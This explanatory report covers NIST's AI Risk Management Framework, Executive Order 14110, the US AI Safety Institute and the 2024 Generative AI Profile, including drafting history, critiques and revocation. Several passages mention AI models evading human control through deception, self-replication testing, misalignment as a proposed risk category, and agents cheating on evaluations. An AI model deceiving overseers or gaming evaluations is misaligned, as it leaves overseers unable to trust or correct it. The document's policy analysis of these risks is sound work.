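# From the AI Risk Management Framework to the US AI Safety Institute: Executive Order 14110 and the Generative AI Profile

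## What was the AI Risk Management Framework, and what made it usable as groundwork?

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a voluntary guide to identifying, measuring and reducing the risks of artificial intelligence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the US Department of Commerce, published it on 26 January 2023. Nine months later President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required NIST to write a companion to the framework covering generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and other content. The US AI Safety Institute (AISI), set up within NIST in November 2023, helped carry out the order. NIST released the companion, the Generative AI Profile, in July 2024. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The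 framework is still in use, though NIST is revising it.

### A standards agency without enforcement powers

Congress created NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. *Remarks of Dr. Alondra Nelson at the AI Risk Management Framework Workshop* (2022) traces its mandate to the Constitution's clause on weights and measures. Its early staff worked on length, mass, temperature and electricity. NIST began evaluating automated fingerprint identification in the 1960s and later tested face, iris and speaker recognition.

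NIST is a non-regulatory agency. It can do research, build test data, run evaluations, take part in standards bodies and publish guidance, but it cannot license an AI product, compel a company to hand over a model for testing, or fine anyone who ignores its advice. Its guidance is binding only when a legislature, a regulator, a customer or a president makes it so.

Elham Tabassi of NIST argued in *Trustworthy AI*, her 2022 testimony to a House subcommittee, that open and collaborative drafting produces guidance that people trust and therefore use. NIST's earlier Cybersecurity Framework, which was voluntary like the AI Risk Management Framework, was already in wide use by then.

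### From Congress's instruction to version 1.0

Congress told NIST to write the AI RMF through the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021. The provision, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 278h–1*, gave NIST two years to work with public and private organisations on "a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". Congress wanted common definitions of properties such as safety, explainability and bias, and methods for assessing them. It also barred NIST from requiring anyone to use particular technology products.

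NIST began with a public request for information in July 2021 and extended the deadline for replies to mid-September. It published a concept paper in December 2021, a first draft in March 2022 and a second in August 2022, and held three workshops during the process. By the time of release, NIST had received about 400 sets of formal comments on the drafts from more than 240 organisations. NIST listed a varied group of commenters during development, including Google, IBM, the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI on one list, and Microsoft, Hugging Face, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Innocence Project on another.

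### The working parts

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how severe its consequences would be, but gives no formula for combining them. Because both matter, a rare error in a drug-dosing system may deserve more attention than a daily error in a playlist. The framework counts harm to individuals, groups, organisations, society and the environment, so a company that considers only its own losses omits most of what the definition covers.

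NIST then describes what a trustworthy system would look like, under seven headings:

- validity and reliability: it does the job it was built for, and does so consistently
- safety: it does not put people, property or the environment in danger
- security and resilience: it resists attack and recovers from mishaps
- accountability and transparency: outsiders can find out how it was made and who answers for it
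- explainability and interpretability: users can learn how it reached an output and what that output means
- privacy: it protects people's personal information and their control over it
- fairness: its makers look for harmful bias and keep it in check

Validity and reliability come first because the other characteristics depend on them. The characteristics can conflict, as when techniques that protect privacy reduce accuracy because data are sparse. NIST leaves such tradeoffs to the people who know the setting.

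The practical part of the framework, its "Core", has four functions. Each divides into categories and then subcategories, and each subcategory describes, in a sentence or two, an outcome that an organisation should achieve.

| Function | What it covers | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Policies, accountability, training and culture across the organisation | 6 | 19 |
| Map | A system's purpose and setting, the people it affects, its possible harms and benefits | 5 | 18 |
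| Measure | Testing and tracking the risks that mapping turned up | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Whether to proceed, how to treat each risk, how to respond to incidents | 4 | 13 |

Organisations can choose among the 72 subcategories instead of treating them as a checklist. NIST expects some to pick a few and others to apply them all, and suggests only that most will want to start with Govern and then Map.

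All four functions involve what NIST calls TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation), which means checking whether a system does what it should. TEVV starts at the design stage, with checks on the assumptions behind a system, and continues after release with monitoring and incident tracking. NIST recommends that the people who build a model not be the ones who verify it.

Measure 2.6, a subcategory on safety, shows how this works in practice. Under it, an organisation evaluates its system regularly and demonstrates before deployment that the system can fail safely and that "its residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance". Residual risk is the risk that remains after the fixes, and risk tolerance is how much of it the organisation will accept.

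Suppose a company wants to sell hospitals a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. Under Map, it would first write down who will use the chatbot, how likely and how harmful a wrong dose would be, and how much of that risk it will accept. To plan its tests, it could turn to the Playbook, NIST's online companion of suggested actions. *Measure*, the Playbook chapter on the function of that name, suggests safety tests that include simulations before live trials, stress tests beyond the system's known limits, and tests that recreate the conditions of past incidents and near-misses. The company might ask the chatbot about drugs absent from its training data and see whether it refers the user to a pharmacist or makes something up. It would also rehearse its response to a failure, time a shutdown, and compare the results with the risk tolerance it set at the start. Under Manage, it would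 decide whether to launch, choose whether to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept each remaining risk, and tell the hospitals what it had left unfixed.

At no step does NIST supply a number. The company sets the tolerance, chooses the tests and decides what counts as a pass.

The framework's last working part is the profile, which applies the functions and subcategories to one setting. A use-case profile might cover hiring or fair housing. A temporal profile records how an organisation manages AI risk now or how it wants to, and the organisation can compare the two to find gaps. A cross-sectoral profile covers models or activities common to many industries. NIST's first example was the use of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The framework prescribed no template for any of these profiles.

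### The people behind it

Tabassi led the work. An electrical engineer by training, she joined NIST in 1999 and spent much of her career on biometrics, where the daily problem is measuring whether a recognition system performs as its maker claims. By 2021 she was chief of staff of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and the federal government's AI standards coordinator. NIST's catalogue lists the framework as Tabassi (2023), *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, with no other author. Many other people contributed to it, and Tabassi thanked the outside contributors at the launch.

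Reva Schwartz came to the subject through work on bias. She is the first named author of a March 2022 NIST report on identifying and managing bias in AI, written with Apostol Vassilev and others and included in the reading list of *Manage*, another chapter of NIST's Playbook. Most work on bias at the time concentrated on unrepresentative data and unfair algorithms. The report added two further sources: the institutions that build and use the system, and the habits of mind of the people who read its output. The AI RMF adopted this three-way division almost unchanged. It also adopted the broader view behind the division, which NIST calls "socio-technical". On this view, a system's risks depend on the people and organisations around it as well as on its code, so a laboratory score alone cannot show whether it is safe to deploy.

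### Why others could build on it

Officials explained at the time why they expected organisations to adopt the framework. Because they did so before Executive Order 14110, their explanations are evidence about adoption, and the argument that the framework was a usable base for the order is partly inference.

Officials spoke mostly about process. When NIST (2021) asked for public input, Tabassi said she hoped a consensus-driven process would encourage wide adoption. In Nextgov's *NIST Prioritizes External Input in Development of AI Risk Management Framework* (2021), she also addressed content, saying that developers, users and evaluators needed a common language for trustworthiness, with room to adapt the terms. She called this critical to the framework's success. Laurie Locascio, NIST's director, came closest to describing the framework as groundwork when she said at its release that she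 expected it to help drive the development of best practices and standards.

Industry accepted the framework, at least in public. NIST collected statements of support from Amazon Web Services, Google, IBM, Microsoft and the US Chamber of Commerce, and IBM's used the phrase "important groundwork". I would not rely heavily on these statements alone, because NIST published them and all are favourable. They also committed the companies to little. Google said its existing governance programme was already in line with the framework, and Microsoft said it was already practising the approaches it liked best. Later evidence is a little firmer. In its comments to NIST on the executive order, Microsoft said it had committed to implementing the framework. News From The States reported that the chief executive of the AI company Moveworks testified to a House committee that his firm followed many of the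 recommendations.

The remaining reasons are inferences, though fairly safe ones. The framework already existed, so nobody had to spend another 18 months negotiating definitions. It also had support in both parties. MeriTalk's *NIST Unveils AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* quotes praise at the launch from Frank Lucas, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, and Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights was received less well. Bloomberg Law's *New AI Framework Offers Guide on Bias, IP, Data Privacy Risks* recounts that Lucas and James Comer, a fellow Republican chairman, complained in a letter that the Blueprint conflicted with NIST's work on matters as basic as the definition of AI. Nelson, whose office had written the Blueprint, replied that the two were complementary. NIST's text was easier to extend for a president who wanted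 to avoid that argument.

Extending the framework also did not require a new law, because a president could direct NIST to use authority it already had. Congress had told NIST to update the framework periodically and had given it a standing mission to develop AI guidelines. In August 2022, Congress added a power to set up testbeds for finding weaknesses in AI systems. It had also authorised up to $93.7 million for this work in 2025, but an authorisation does not itself provide the money.

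Finally, the framework's profiles gave NIST a way to add guidance on generative AI. NIST had acknowledged in an appendix that earlier guidance could not "confront the challenging risks related to generative AI", and the 2023 framework barely addressed them. A cross-sectoral profile could cover these risks without changing the 72 subcategories or the seven characteristics.

### What the framework left undone

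The framework had serious gaps as a base for governing the most capable models. It is voluntary, and NIST admits that using it will not by itself give an organisation the right incentives. Andrew Burt, a lawyer who advised companies on AI, saw an advantage in this. In an interview with the news site Datanami, carried by AIwire (2023), he said he expected the framework to set "the standard of care", the level of caution against which courts judge negligence. If he was right, the framework would have some indirect legal force.

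The framework is also addressed to organisations. Most subcategories describe things a company should have in place, such as a documented process or a trained team, and a company could have all of them and still release a dangerous model. NIST says that where catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop until the risks can be managed. But it doesn't provide a test or capability threshold for recognising that point, or appoint an outside judge.

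Some of this was Congress's choice, since the statute called for a voluntary framework. The rest follows from aims NIST set at the start. It wanted guidance that would suit any AI technology, sector, or legal regime, so it offered a catalogue of outcomes instead of uniform requirements. It also held that acceptable risk depends on the application, because an error rate that is tolerable in one use may not be in another, and because laws and industry norms differ.

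A more basic obstacle was that, according to NIST, experts had not agreed on robust, verifiable ways to measure AI risk. NIST also reported that laboratory results may not match what happens in real use. Without agreed measurements, a threshold for a particular model would have been hard to defend. Tabassi told the House subcommittee in 2022 that NIST's efforts were only a small part of the research needed to test trustworthy AI.

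## What did Executive Order 14110 tell NIST to do, and what came of it?

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It gave federal agencies more than a hundred assignments for the first year, on subjects from visas to prison management. NIST's main assignments fit on one page, in section 4.1(a) of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). NIST had 270 days to finish them, until 26 July 2024.

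Several of the assignments concern "dual-use foundation models". The order defines such a model as one that is trained on broad data, generally without human labelling, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), and works across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order's examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer adds safeguards to prevent users from misusing it.

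The order singled out a class of models by what they could do, regardless of how their owners meant to use them, whereas the AI RMF ties risk largely to how an organisation uses a system.

The order defines red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Dedicated teams usually do this by acting as adversaries, often in a controlled setting and with the developer. They may look for discriminatory outputs, unexpected behaviour or openings for misuse, so the term covers tests of a hiring tool as well as tests for weapons knowledge.

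### The five tasks in section 4.1(a)

NIST finished the first task, the Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), on the day of the deadline.

NIST also had to write a companion to its Secure Software Development Framework, a guide to producing software that resists attack. That companion, SP 800-218A, is also final. NIST's 9 October progress sheet, *Carrying Out Executive Order 14110* (2024), explains that ordinary software guidance needed extending because an attacker can corrupt a generative model by planting malicious training data, without touching the code.

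The task on dangerous capabilities was looser. To meet the deadline, NIST only had to launch "an initiative to create guidance and benchmarks" for evaluating what AI can do, especially in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. NIST announced its GenAI challenge on 29 April 2024 and launched ARIA, a programme for testing AI in conditions closer to real use, on 28 May. Neither was mainly about cyberattacks or pathogens. The White House described the GenAI challenge as a way to develop methods for detecting AI-generated content.

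Biden asked NIST for red-teaming guidelines and procedures that developers could follow when testing their models. NIST took public comments until 2 February 2024 and planned to combine them with the work of its Generative AI Public Working Group, an open group of outside advisers. On 26 July it released a draft, AI 800-1, on managing the misuse of dual-use foundation models. The draft was closer to the guidance Biden had requested on managing such models than to the red-teaming procedures.

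Finally, NIST had to work with the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation to help make testbeds available. It released Dioptra, free software for measuring how much particular attacks degrade an AI system's performance. The Department of Energy separately had to build tools for evaluating nuclear, biological and chemical threats, and by October 2024 it had used its tools to test models for nuclear risks.

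The capability and red-teaming work was unfinished a year after the order. In October 2024, a national security memorandum directed the AI Safety Institute to establish benchmarks for AI capabilities and issue guidance on safety testing, according to the Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute*.

### The smaller assignments

Section 4.5 covered synthetic content, meaning images, video, audio and text that algorithms have generated or significantly altered. Commerce had to report on ways to trace where content came from, label synthetic content (for example with watermarks), detect it, and stop generative AI from producing child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. NIST prepared a memo for the Secretary of Commerce to send to the White House and a longer public report, AI 100-4.

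Section 9 called for NIST guidelines on differential privacy, a mathematical way of sharing information about a group while limiting what anyone can learn about an individual member. A vendor can advertise a differential privacy guarantee that protects very little. NIST's guidelines, SP 800-226, explain how to judge what a guarantee does and does not cover.

Section 11 required Commerce to write a plan, guided by the AI RMF's principles, for how the United States would promote AI standards abroad. NIST wrote the plan, AI 100-5. For biosecurity, section 4.4 required NIST to work with companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA on better ways to screen orders for dangerous sequences.

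The table pairs each task with its main product. NIST reported on capability evaluation, red-teaming and testbeds together, so the pairings in those three rows are approximate.

| Task | Deadline | Result | Final or draft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF companion for generative AI | 26 July 2024 | AI 600-1 | Final |
| Secure software companion | 26 July 2024 | SP 800-218A | Final |
| Initiative on evaluating capabilities | 26 July 2024 | GenAI challenge, ARIA | Programmes launched |
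| Red-teaming guidelines | 26 July 2024 | AI 800-1 | Draft |
| Testbeds | 26 July 2024 | Dioptra | Software released |
| Synthetic content report | 26 June 2024 | Memo, then AI 100-4 | Report final in November 2024 |
| Differential privacy guidelines | 29 October 2024 | SP 800-226 | Draft at the deadline, final in March 2025 |
| Plan for global AI standards | 26 July 2024 | AI 100-5 | Final |
| DNA and RNA screening | 27 April 2024 | Work with industry | Under way in October 2024 |

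### How voluntary guidance was to gain force

Other parts of the order would have put some legal weight behind NIST's documents.

Section 4.2 required the Secretary of Commerce to make developers of potential dual-use foundation models report to the government. They had to disclose their training plans, who held each model's weights (its learned parameters), how they protected those weights, and how the model performed in red-team tests "based on guidance developed by NIST". Until that guidance existed, they had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication.

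The order used computing power as a stand-in for a model's capabilities, because a company cannot always know in advance what a model will be able to do. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report if a cluster could theoretically perform more than 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

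Commerce sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. In October the White House said that companies had reported red-team results, training plans and computing clusters. Commerce also proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September, under which companies would report every quarter on their plans for the next six months. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds, and that the threshold for models was above "all or virtually all models in use". Public comments closed on 11 October, and Commerce never issued a final rule.

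The proposed rule also weakened the connection to NIST. It called for results from "relevant AI red-team testing" but left out the order's reference to NIST guidance. Even the order's original wording required companies only to report their results, not to pass any test.

Section 4.3 could have gone further by leading to mandatory guidelines based on the AI RMF. It gave the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) 180 days to incorporate the framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. White House officials then had another 240 days to coordinate steps by agencies to require the guidelines, or suitable parts of them.

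DHS published the guidelines on 29 April 2024. They follow the AI RMF's four functions, as Nextgov's *AI could be tapped to design weapons of mass destruction, DHS warns* (2024) describes, but DHS (2024) presented them as something for owners and operators to "consider". DHS's next product was also a set of recommendations, covered in Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024). The 240 days ran out on 25 December 2024, less than four weeks before Biden left office, and the guidelines remained voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that DHS issued directives in March 2025 to hand most infrastructure risk management to the states.

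Parts of the AI RMF became mandatory for a while for federal agencies, though not for the companies building the most capable models. Section 10.1 of the order directed the Office of Management and Budget to set minimum practices for federal uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety, drawing on both the AI RMF and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The resulting memorandum, M-24-10, required agencies to assess, test and monitor such systems.

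### An order without an institute

Commerce announced the AI Safety Institute two days after Biden signed the order, which never mentions such an institute. The order does create an AI Safety and Security Board to advise DHS and call for new AI research institutes, but these are different bodies. An announcement carried in Fierce Network's *NIST seeks collaborators for consortium supporting AI safety* (2023) called the institute and its consortium of outside organisations "part of NIST's response" to the order.

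The institute therefore relied on NIST's existing legal authority. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), the official notice inviting members, cites existing laws, including the statute that lets federal laboratories sign research agreements with outsiders and the section of the U.S. Code under which Congress had ordered the AI RMF. The order gave the institute its work and much of the political reason for creating it, but no law established it by name.

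Supporters saw the institute's lack of authorisation from Congress as a weakness. In July 2024, the Federation of American Scientists (2024) and other groups sent the Senate Commerce Committee a letter with 50 signatories asking Congress to authorise the institute. Congress had still not written the duties of the institute's successor, CAISI, into law when Transformer published *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* in 2026. One advantage of this arrangement was that a president could revoke the order without abolishing the institute.

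### Did the order overreach?

The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order on the grounds that it hindered innovation and promoted left-wing ideas. The order did cover collective bargaining, housing discrimination and civil rights, so people who wanted only security rules had plenty to object to.

The legal complaint was narrower and, I think, stronger. To compel companies to report, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president collect information about whether American industry can support national defence. Reports on whether a chatbot can replicate itself differ considerably from a survey of factories. Commerce replied that arms makers and cybersecurity firms would build these models into their products, so the government needed to know whether the models were reliable and secure. It also wanted warning of capabilities that an enemy might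 use. That argument is reasonable for military uses, but applying it to general-purpose models as a class stretches the law, and Congress did not pass a statute that could have settled the matter.

The reporting burden was small. Commerce estimated it at 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents, or about 330 hours each if 15 companies reported. But critics could fairly argue that the scheme was likely to grow. Commerce expected more companies to become involved as the technology advanced, although it could also raise the threshold, and section 4.3 pointed openly towards regulation.

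Defenders of the order pointed to its results. The White House said agencies had completed every action due in the first year on time, and that the government was now seeing safety results from the developers of the most powerful systems. The claim about timing is generous, since NIST's guidance on dual-use models and on differential privacy was still in draft. The reporting is better evidence for the defence, because without a legal requirement a company could have kept its red-team results to itself.

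### Revocation and what survived

According to GAO, Congress's audit office, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, through Executive Order 14148. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. The new order required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with a new policy of sustaining American dominance in AI.

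The parts of the order with legal force fared worst. The reporting scheme lost its legal basis, and the Office of Management and Budget issued two new memoranda on federal use and purchasing of AI. The AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 export regulation that restricted the transfer of some models' weights, had also adopted the computing threshold, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains. But Commerce announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding that rule, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

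NIST's AI 600-1, SP 800-218A, AI 100-4 and AI 100-5 remained available as voluntary guidance after the order was revoked, because their effect had never depended on it. NIST also finished SP 800-226 after the revocation.

On 2 June 2026, Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which again addressed the most capable models. It sets up a voluntary framework that may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). The order expressly disclaims any power to require licences, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. The Treasury leads the work on securing these models, together with the defence and homeland security departments. NIST is among the agencies they consult, according to the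 Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which describes the change since 2023 as a move from AI safety to AI security.

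## What does the Generative AI Profile say, and who drafted it?

NIST released the Generative AI Profile, formally titled *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, on 26 July 2024, three months after publishing a draft for comment. The profile applies the AI RMF to generative AI across all industries. It describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, followed by more than 30 pages of actions organisations can take against them. Like the framework, the profile is voluntary.

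### The drafters and the working group

In the profile, NIST thanks eight people as contributors: Elham Tabassi, Reva Schwartz, Martin Stanley, Kamie Roberts, Jesse Dunietz, Patrick Hall, Chloe Autio and Shomik Jain. NIST's catalogue, however, lists all eight as authors, under the citation Autio, Schwartz and colleagues (2024), *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*.

NIST describes the eight as "NIST staff and guest researchers." Tabassi, who had led the work on the AI RMF, was on the staff. An appendix names Schwartz and Stanley among the NIST staff who led the profile's working group. NIST gives no position for the other five.

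The profile's contact address is the NIST AI Innovation Lab, part of the Information Technology Laboratory, which had also produced the AI RMF. So the profile came from the same part of NIST as the framework, even though the AI Safety Institute already existed. The institute wrote AI 800-1, a draft on misuse that NIST released the same day as the profile.

Most of the outside advice came through the Generative AI Public Working Group, which met online. The group had more than 2,500 members by April 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New Actions to Implement President Biden's Executive Order*. NIST limited the group to four subjects.

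Governance covered the rules an organisation sets for itself and its suppliers. Content provenance means recording where a piece of content came from and who has changed it, for example with a watermark. On incident disclosure, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* notes that no formal channels existed for reporting AI incidents. NIST suggested that organisations develop guidelines for public reporting.

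The fourth subject was pre-deployment testing, whose methods NIST acknowledged were weak. Passing a professional licensing exam does not show that a model would be reliable in that profession, and attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules may not measure its reliability systematically. To supplement such tests, NIST recommended surveys and focus groups, field tests under realistic conditions, and red-teaming by specialists, members of the public or both.

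These four subjects heavily shaped the profile, and NIST says the suggested actions "primarily address these considerations". Provenance appears even in entries on supplier contracts, staff training and user surveys.

### Twelve risks and 212 actions

| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or design tools for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons |
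| Confabulation | False content stated with confidence, often called hallucination |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, threats, hate speech, encouragement of self-harm or crime |
| Data privacy | Leaking personal information, or inferring it |
| Environmental impacts | Energy use and emissions from training and running models |
| Harmful bias and homogenisation | Amplified discrimination, uneven performance across groups and languages, overly uniform output |
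| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance on a system, needless distrust of it, emotional attachment to it |
| Information integrity | Misinformation and disinformation on a large scale |
| Information security | Help for hackers, and attacks on the AI system itself |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works, exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Synthetic child sexual abuse material and intimate images of adults made without consent |
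| Value chain and component integration | Data, models and software from suppliers that nobody has vetted or can trace |

After describing each risk, NIST lists the trustworthiness characteristics from the older AI RMF that the risk threatens. For confabulation, these are validity, safety, fairness and explainability. The lists do little to distinguish the risks, because ten of the twelve threaten safety and the value chain risk threatens all seven characteristics.

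The actions come next, in tables organized by AI RMF subcategory. Each action has a code, at least a sentence of advice, and tags for the risks it addresses. Below each table, NIST lists the kinds of work involved, such as procurement or testing. A company that already uses the AI RMF can therefore add these actions to the subcategories it has in place.

| Function | Subcategories with actions | Actions |
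|---|---|---|
| Govern | 15 of 19 | 58 |
| Map | 9 of 18 | 39 |
| Measure | 16 of 22 | 72 |
| Manage | 9 of 13 | 43 |
| Total | 49 of 72 | 212 |

### One entry in practice

GV-1.3-003 is among the entries most relevant to advanced models. It is the third action under Govern 1.3, the subcategory on matching the level of risk management to the organisation's risk tolerance. NIST advises organisations to establish "a test plan and response policy, before developing highly capable models", and to evaluate them periodically for dangers involving CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. NIST tags the entry for CBRN information and information security, and assigns the work to governance and oversight, so it falls to managers as well as engineers.

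Before the main training run, a developer following this entry would write down the questions its tests should answer, such as whether the model could guide a novice through steps in making a pathogen that a search engine would not supply, or find and exploit an unknown flaw in common software. It would also decide who runs the tests and how often, and whether each result would lead to release, to more safeguards and a retest, or to a stop.

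Neighbouring entries add some detail to the plan. GV-1.3-002 calls for minimum thresholds as part of the decision to deploy, and GV-1.3-007 calls for a plan to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk. GV-2.1-004 calls for involving national security professionals when a system may raise national security risks. Under MS-1.3-003, people who run red-teaming and similar exercises should not also develop the model.

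Planning starts before the model exists, which improves on the 2023 framework. That framework's main safety subcategory requires a demonstration before deployment. But NIST doesn't define "highly capable", set an interval between tests, or name a result that should stop development. NIST leaves those decisions to the developer, as it does throughout the AI RMF.

### From the April draft to the July text

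The profile's list of actions shrank by about half between April and July 2024. The draft had more than 400, while NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools* gives "just over 200" for the final version. Some later descriptions confuse the two versions. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the final text, for example, still gives the figure as over 400.

The number of risks probably did not change after the draft. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced that the draft had 13, but Hogan Lovells' *Mitigating Generative AI Risks* counts 12, and SIIA (2024), the comments of a trade group called the Software & Information Industry Association, lists all 12. NIST renamed a few of the risks. "Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization" became "Harmful Bias and Homogenization", and the heading for dangerous and violent material gained the word "hateful".

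NIST dropped the "foundational" label from the final tables, a less visible change that mattered more to companies. In the draft, the label had marked actions that organisations should treat as a minimum. SIIA counted over 315 of them, objected that no single set could suit every developer, user and system, and worried about the cost to small firms.

SIIA had singled out one foundational action that included sharing data publicly or privately so that others could reproduce results. It said this could expose trade secrets and create a security risk. The final text omits that action. BSA (2024), another software trade group, had asked NIST to revise its advice on independent audits and to tailor its advice on red-teaming to the circumstances. In the final version, the rigour of independent evaluations should be proportionate to the risks.

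NIST did not explain the cuts in the final profile or its announcement. They match much of what the trade groups requested, but that does not prove the trade groups caused them. A list of 400 actions was hard to use, and NIST also received comments from a wide range of others, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Queer in AI, the attorneys general of Tennessee and 13 other states, and METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test advanced models.

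### Objections to the final text

Removing the minimum set left open which actions should come first, a question SIIA had also raised. The profile doesn't rank its actions, so drawing up terms of service (GV-4.2-001) has the same standing as planning how to halt a dangerous system. NIST says priorities depend on the system and its use. That is true when comparing a hospital chatbot with an image generator, but it is less persuasive for the few actions aimed at catastrophic harm, which NIST could have set apart without burdening small firms.

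It is also unclear who should take which actions. SIIA and BSA wanted NIST to match actions to an organisation's role, because a company that licenses a model can't document training data it has never seen. NIST accepts that some actions for developers may not suit deployers, but leaves organisations to work out which.

The profile also has no actions for half the subcategories under Map, or for Manage 1.1, which concerns whether a system's development or deployment should proceed at all. These gaps result largely from the choice of four subjects for the working group. NIST said it might add the missing subcategories later, and told organisations to keep using the AI RMF and its Playbook for generative AI in the meantime. The profile covers some of the missing material elsewhere, such as deployment thresholds under Govern 1.3.

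Some critics doubted that generative AI needed its own list of risks. SIIA argued that all of the draft's twelve risks except the environmental one fit under the AI RMF's existing characteristics. The Electronic Privacy Information Center likewise wanted NIST to treat these risks as extensions of general AI risks (EPIC 2024). NIST kept the list but linked each risk to the characteristics. This was a reasonable compromise, because a developer looking for advice on hallucinations will not search under "valid and reliable".

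The profile's most serious omission is the risk of AI systems escaping their makers' control. NIST restricted the profile to risks with existing evidence and left out "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future GAI systems". Yet Executive Order 14110 had named evading human control through deception as one of the capabilities that define a dual-use foundation model. A footnote in the profile quotes the order's definition but stops before the dangerous capabilities.

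The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on extreme risks from AI, proposed a separate category called "Misalignment" in its *Comments on NIST AI RMF* (2024), for systems whose objectives or behaviour depart from what people intend or expect. MIRI also wanted developers of powerful systems to make a positive case that those systems were safe. NIST did not add the category, though the final profile mentions autonomous agents and the theft of model weights in an entry on security.

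NIST's caution is defensible, because a measurement agency loses credibility if it tells companies to manage things nobody can measure. The drafts also had modest aims. One person quoted in Tech Policy Press' *NIST Unveils Draft Guidance Reports Following Biden's AI Executive Order* (2024) described them as "laying more bricks in the wall" and said they did not try to be comprehensive. But NIST applied its rule unevenly. It included CBRN weapons even though it described much of that danger as in the future and some of the capabilities as beyond existing tools. It could have treated loss of control the same way, with a short description and a few actions for monitoring it.

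### What NIST believed about models in 2024

The profile's statements about what models can do date from mid-2024. NIST relied on then-recent studies in which language models gave little more help with biological weapons than an ordinary search engine, and concluded that the best models at the time of those studies did not substantially raise the likelihood of a biological attack. It was less reassuring about cyberattacks, noting reports that models could already find some vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them.

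The biological finding still had limits. *NIST seeks comments on draft AI guidance documents*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that one of the studies, from the research organisation RAND, applied only to models accessed through the developer's own service. The result does not carry over to open models, because anyone who can download a model's weights can try to remove its safeguards.

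Neither finding is a guide to current systems. According to a NIST slide presentation (2026), by March 2026 the AI Safety Institute's successor, CAISI, was assessing models for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. NIST also listed attacks on previously unknown software flaws among the threats that AI had created or increased. CAISI had also published research on AI agents that try to cheat on evaluations. Such cheating falls far short of escaping human control, but it fits MIRI's definition of misalignment, the category NIST had left out less than two years earlier.

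### Legal uptake

Soon after the profile's release, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine suggested that companies following it might be able to cite it in their defence against claims of negligence, bias or copyright infringement. The firm sells advice on AI RMF compliance, so it has an interest in that view.

Texas has since written such a defence into law, though following the profile is still optional. Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review can avoid liability if it substantially complies with the latest version of the profile or another recognised risk management framework. Because the act refers to the latest version, a revision by NIST would change the Texas standard without a vote by the Texas legislature.

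Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, offered a comparable defence based on the AI RMF rather than the profile. In 2025, the legislature postponed the act's effective date.

### The instruction to revise the framework

The White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the AI RMF. As NIST reports it, the instruction names the framework but not the profile, which has far more material on these subjects.

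Information integrity, one of the twelve risks, is largely about misinformation and disinformation. The section on bias describes image generators that underrepresent women, racial minorities and people with disabilities when asked for pictures of chief executives or judges. The section on the environment cites an estimate that training one language model can emit as much carbon as 300 return flights from New York to San Francisco.

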